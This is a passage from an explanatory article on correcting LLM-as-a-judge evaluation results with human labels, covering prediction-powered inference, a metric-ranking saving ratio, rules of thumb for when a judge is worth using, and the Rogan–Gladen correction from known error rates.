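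Gao and colleagues use this to rank metrics. For each pair of systems, they calculate the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on every input. They then square the correlation between these differences and average the squares over all pairs of systems. They call this average the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that a team using the metric with PPI would need about 40% fewer human labels on average.

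Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently favours the worse system can still have a high ratio. PPI can use such a metric by giving it a negative weight. The ratio therefore measures how useful a metric is alongside human labels, not whether a team can rely on the metric alone.

The ratio also separates metrics more clearly than existing measures do. The 2023 Japanese–English data included 35 metrics, which make 595 pairs. Differences were significant in 500 pairs using the saving ratio and in 338 using soft pairwise accuracy, which recent WMT contests used to rank metrics. Rankings by saving ratio also changed less when the researchers used only part of the data.

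Gao and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems using only scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge for translation. The intervals were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When the researchers combined GEMBA's scores with human labels through PPI, the intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

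The researchers used 20 to 200 labeled inputs and 800 unlabeled ones. In simulations with few labels, the standard PPI test produced too many false positives. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the differences to see what chance alone could produce, was more reliable but less likely to detect a real difference.

### When a judge is worth including

Arawjo offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether a judge is worth using. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is at least 0.4, combining the two is about as informative as having 1.5 times as many human labels. If it is below 0.2, Arawjo suggests using the human labels alone or improving the judge. These thresholds correspond to correlations of about 0.63 and 0.45, or to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.4 on pass-or-fail labels.

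The rule leaves out what a label costs. The judge that saved 19% of the pairs for the team comparing A and B falls just below the lower threshold. Saving $900 may not justify the effort of setting up the analysis, but saving $11,000 on experts probably would.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version and gives no PPI results for fewer than 15. With very few labels, the team cannot estimate the weight λ well, and the combined estimate can be worse than one from the human labels alone. When the same requests go to both versions, people should label both answers to each sampled request, because the correction needs the difference between them.

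If the judge's scores match all 30 human labels, PPI has no errors to correct and treats the judge as perfect, although it may well be wrong on some outputs outside this small sample. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up outputs for each version, with the judge slightly too high on one and slightly too low on the other, and disclosing this in the report.

Even a small sample of human labels can correct a seriously biased judge. In Arawjo's simulated example, the judge's bias toward long answers hid a 1.5-point improvement. With 15 human labels per version, PPI estimated the improvement at 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32, without anyone having to identify the length bias.

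### Correcting a pass rate from known error rates

A team that already knows how often its judge is wrong can correct a pass rate without labeling any new outputs. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also give some healthy people a positive result and miss some sick ones.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, q₁ the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad outputs that it rejects. These two shares are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge's pass rate p combines the good outputs it correctly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

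p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the earlier invented example of two equally good versions, the judge passed 90% of A's good outputs, rejected 80% of its bad ones and gave A a pass rate of 69%. The correction gives (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 70%, which is A's true pass rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments that a judge had classified as similar or dissimilar. On labeled pairs, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If such a judge classified 10% of new pairs as similar (an invented figure), the corrected rate would be about 8.1%. If it classified fewer than 3.2% as similar, the formula would give a negative number, and the researchers reported zero instead. Their confidence intervals included the uncertainty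 in the judge's error rates, which matters because those rates came from only 164 labels.

The correction fails if the error rates do not apply to the new outputs. In the example of equally good versions, the judge rejected only 60% of B's bad outputs and gave B a pass rate of 75%. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on A gives (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 ≈ 79%, which increases B's false lead from 6 points to almost 9. Using B's own error rates gives the correct 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a team can reuse error rates for another model only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a different estimator, and one version allows the judge's accuracy to vary between kinds of output.

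The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing. The denominator is then close to zero, so a small error in p or in the error rates produces a large error in the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds to the correction a confidence interval and a method of choosing which labels to collect to make that interval as short as possible.

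Even for a good judge, a few human labels may not be enough to correct its error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to measure how often models recommended items that were not in a catalog. For the film catalog MovieLens, people had found only three such items to measure the judge's specificity on, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

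The correction cannot estimate the true failure rate when a judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If such a judge flags nothing, the true failure rate could be zero or substantial, and only human labels can show which. When the judge did flag something, the researchers could estimate the true rate only very roughly, because they had measured the judge's sensitivity on patterns of failure but needed its sensitivity on single turns of a conversation.

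If the team has fresh human labels for the system it is evaluating, PPI is better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example with 200 labels, the judge passed 138 of 144 good outputs and rejected 32 of 56 bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.958 and its specificity 0.571. The correction gives 70.1%, with a typical error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 3.2 points from using the human labels alone. PPI reduces the error to 2.6 points.

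This is because the correction gives the judge too much weight. When the error rates come from the same random sample, the correction is equivalent to the PPI formula with λ = 1/(q₁ + q₀ − 1), which is 1.89 here instead of the best value of 0.62. Chen and colleagues show that for pass-or-fail labels and verdicts, no unbiased method is more precise in large samples than PPI with the best weight.

Measuring the error rates can still be worthwhile, because they show whether the judge misses failures or raises false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. The test sets a stricter pass mark when the error rates are estimated from few human labels, so that an unsafe model is unlikely to pass because of a lucky estimate. It passes safe models less often than tests based on PPI do, but a team that learns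 from the error rates that its judge misses failures can rewrite the judge's prompt or choose another judge, and then measure the error rates again on new labels.
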